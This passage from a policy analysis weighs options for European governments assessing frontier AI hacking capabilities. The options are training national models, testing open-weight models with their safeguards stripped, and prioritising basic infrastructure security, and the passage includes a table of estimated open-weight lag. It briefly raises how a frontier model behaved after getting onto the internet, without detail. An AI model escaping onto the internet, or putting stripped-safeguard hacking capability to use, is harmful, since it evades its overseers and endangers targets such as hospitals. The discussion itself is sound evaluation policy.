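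Woodward and Rogoyski consider it almost impossible to compete with the US and China, but they would still invest in what a medium-sized country can afford, above all in training people. That training may be the most useful part of a European project for assessing American models, because engineers who had trained a large model would know where to look for hidden weaknesses in someone else's. They could not, however, learn what Mythos can do just by having a European model.

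### Testing open-weight models instead

Authorities can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and study its internal workings without anyone's permission. If open-weight models match the abilities of the leading US models after a few months, a government could use them to measure those abilities a little late and prepare for them. How well this works depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

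| Estimate | What it rests on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barczentewicz | Own experience of coding with GLM-5.2, and a coding benchmark | 5 to 6 months behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| CEPS | The general gap between closed and open models | About 6 months |

AISI's figure is the most relevant because it comes from measuring hacking ability. Barczentewicz's is partly a personal impression, but it is useful because Chinese developers are often suspected of tuning their models to do well on public tests. If a lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model as good at hacking would have been expected between August and November 2026. It could have taken longer, because Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend.

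CEPS sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, provided that early access reaches smaller organisations as well as companies like Amazon and Apple. Barczentewicz doubts that being a few months behind is a small disadvantage. Because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to protect a whole network, a hospital needs to find its weaknesses before criminals get an equally good model. An open-weight model can't give the hospital that head start, because everyone can download it on the same day.

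A government that tested GLM-5.2 would learn what criminals could now do without an American company's permission. This is probably the best use of a small institute's time, but the government would not learn whether Fable 5's safeguards held, how Mythos 5 behaved when it got onto the internet, or whether the next American model was an ordinary improvement or a much larger one. It would also have no warning if the American developer had made progress in biology that open-weight developers had not yet matched. The AI Office's experts similarly call models behind the frontier an "imperfect substitute".

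The open-weight option has a political weakness too. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked its allies to do the same, the US would control both their main supply of models and their fallback. Governments could at least keep copies of the models they already had, because released weights are nearly impossible to recall. CEPS gives the example of DeepSeek, whose app Italy banned within 72 hours, although anyone could still download the model's weights.

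### Spending on basic security first

Woodward and Rogoyski are also the clearest sceptics about prioritising frontier AI. They note that the AI-assisted attack campaigns documented so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services exposed to the internet. In their view, AI makes such attacks faster and more numerous but does not yet let attackers into networks with sound basic security. They conclude that, for now, a country with limited money would protect itself better by improving the basic security of its critical infrastructure than by training its own advanced model.

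The evidence on real attacks supports them, but assuming this will last is risky. Nobody had noticed the OpenBSD flaw before Mythos Preview found it, and a hospital cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported. Good basic security would still limit how far an intruder could get. Attempting an attack is also cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company for about £65 per attempt.

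Woodward and Rogoyski's comparison is about building a national model, which costs billions. It is a much weaker argument against testing, since the fees and salaries for a useful series of tests might come to $600,000 or less, far too little to secure a country's hospitals. Testing would compete with hospital security more for staff than for money, because the people who can run a realistic hacking test are often the ones who could repair a hospital's network.
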